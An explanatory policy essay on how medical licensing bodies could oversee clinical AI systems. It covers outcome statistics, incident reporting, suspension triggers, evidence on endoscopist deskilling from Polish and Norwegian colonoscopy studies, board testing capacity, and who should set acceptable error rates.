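Outcomes can reveal errors that no reviewer would recognize. If patients whose blood thinners are renewed by an AI bleed more than similar patients treated by doctors, something is wrong even if every renewal looked reasonable. But small differences take many patients to detect. If 2 percent of patients normally have a bad outcome, a regulator would need about 14,000 patients treated by AI and as many treated by doctors to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 2.5 percent. The two groups would also have to be similar, which is hard to ensure if healthier people choose the AI.

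A fair comparison also requires knowing how often professionals are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an estimate that outpatient diagnostic errors affect about 12 million American adults a year, or roughly one in 20. But Southwick (2026) reports in *Ezekiel Emanuel* that Emanuel says nobody has a good measure of how often doctors misdiagnose. Without one, a regulator that counts an AI's errors can't tell whether patients would have been safer with a doctor.

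Incident reports are better than tests at revealing problems that nobody thought to measure. A pharmacist might notice that an AI keeps renewing a recalled drug, a case no test designer had included. If a fault injures one patient at each of 50 clinics, each clinic may treat it as bad luck, and only someone who sees all 50 reports will recognize the pattern. But reports can't show an error rate, because many incidents go unreported. To encourage reporting, American aviation has NASA, which doesn't punish pilots, collect confidential reports. It also waives penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Medical boards would find this hard to copy, because the board receiving a doctor's report can also take away the doctor's license. Alon Bergman told Penn LDI that hospitals should set up reporting of harm from AI now, without waiting for federal rules.

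The power to suspend a system limits the harm its errors do, though it doesn't catch them. Regulators are more likely to use it if they set the trigger in advance and make the first step mild. Suppose a state tolerates one serious error in 10,000 cases, and reviewers check 3,000 random cases a month. A system that just meets the standard would show two or more errors in a month only about once every two years. If its error rate rose tenfold, it would show that many in about four months out of five. Two errors in a month could therefore trigger a return to the previous version, or to per-case review, while the company investigates. Neither step would leave patients without care, as long as enough people were still able to do the reviews.

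### Whether people keep the skill to check

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. In late 2021 the centers began using AI that highlights possible polyps, on some days but not others. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4 percent of patients on days without AI and 25.3 percent with it, so even with AI they did no better than before.

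Different patients or busier doctors could account for some of the decline. Poland suspended its screening program at the start of 2022, and the centers did nearly twice as many of the studied colonoscopies in the later period as in the earlier one. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect what they find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't fall.

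A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
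| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The improvement with AI was statistically reliable only for the less experienced doctors. Some of these doctors did few colonoscopies in the trial's last phase, and they were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a decline in unassisted detection. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no such decline, but it has the same problem.

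Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, reasonably calls the evidence inconsistent.

The Polish situation matters more for oversight. If a regulator suspends an AI, doctors will have to work the next day with whatever skill they kept while relying on it. The same is true in the power outages and cyberattacks for which Emanuel thinks hospitals will still need skilled doctors. Neither study covers people who learn with AI from their first day, because even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. Eric Bressman calls the risk that such people never develop the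 skill "never-skilling".

Licensing bodies could require reviewers to show periodically that they can work without AI. If the AI helps, practicing without it on patients means some get worse care. At the Polish centers' later rates, doctors would find adenomas in about three fewer patients per 100 colonoscopies without AI than with it. Practicing on recorded cases avoids this harm and also shows how many errors each reviewer catches, which a regulator needs to know to interpret a sample.

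### What licensing bodies would need

American licensing bodies mostly examine people and investigate complaints, and few are ready to test software. Most medical boards whose minutes Sherman cited hadn't put AI on the agenda, and California's therapy board expected to handle its new AI complaints with half an analyst position. To use the methods above, licensing bodies would need at least the following.

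To test an AI system, a licensing board needs cases that developers have not seen and answers that are correct. Ansari and colleagues show how hard it is to get the answers right. After they corrected the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used AI test, only 116 of the 202 questions remained, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47 to 79 percent. A board using the original answer key could have failed a system for giving correct answers, so it would need to pay experts to settle disputed answers and let developers appeal.

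The board should draw its own random sample of cases rather than rely on data the company selected. For each case, it should see what information the AI had, which version was running and what happened to the patient. In Utah, the company's own physicians reviewed the renewals. A board would probably need a new statute to demand such records from a software company, and agreements with hospitals to learn about outcomes.

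A medical board needs statisticians and engineers as well as clinicians. Hiring separate teams to test the same few products would be wasteful, so the more than 60 medical boards could share one team or rely on the fee-funded federal office that Bergman's team proposes. But a tester that depends on fees may want to please the developers who pay them, so developers should owe the same fee whether their products pass or fail. Each hospital would still have to check how a system performs on its own patients, which Bergman calls "nonnegotiable".

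Physicians may lose work if an AI system passes review, and its maker loses money if it fails, so neither is an independent reviewer. But excluding everyone with a stake would exclude most people who understand the work. Boards could instead mix the AI's answers with those of human professionals and hide which is which, so that a reviewer who wants the AI to fail doesn't know which answers to mark down. They could also hire reviewers from other states, whose income doesn't depend on the result.

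### Who decides that AI has passed

Technical work can establish an AI's error rate, but not how low that rate must be. Emanuel notes that people forgive a death caused by a person more readily than one caused by a machine, so the public may want AI to be much safer than doctors before it works alone. But waiting for a much safer AI can harm patients in the meantime. Suppose doctors make a serious error in one case in 1,000, and an available AI does so in one in 2,000. If a state with a million cases a year waits for an AI that errs in only one in 10,000, its patients will suffer 500 more serious errors each year than if it used the available AI.

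Legislators are better placed than a medical board or a developer to set the acceptable error rate for each kind of task, because they answer to patients as well as to both industries. They could first hear from clinicians about which errors do the most harm. An independent tester would then report whether a system meets the rate, and the licensing body would grant or withdraw permission for it to work without per-case review.

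The test results should come from the setting where the AI will work. Commenting on federal plans to review AI models before release, Bergman said that "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". The same model could be safe for renewing prescriptions in a clinic with full records but dangerous in an app without them, so passing in one setting shouldn't count as passing in the other.

Legislators should also set the acceptable error rate before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a profession unhappy that an AI did well can ask for a lower rate, and a company unhappy that it did badly can ask for a higher one.
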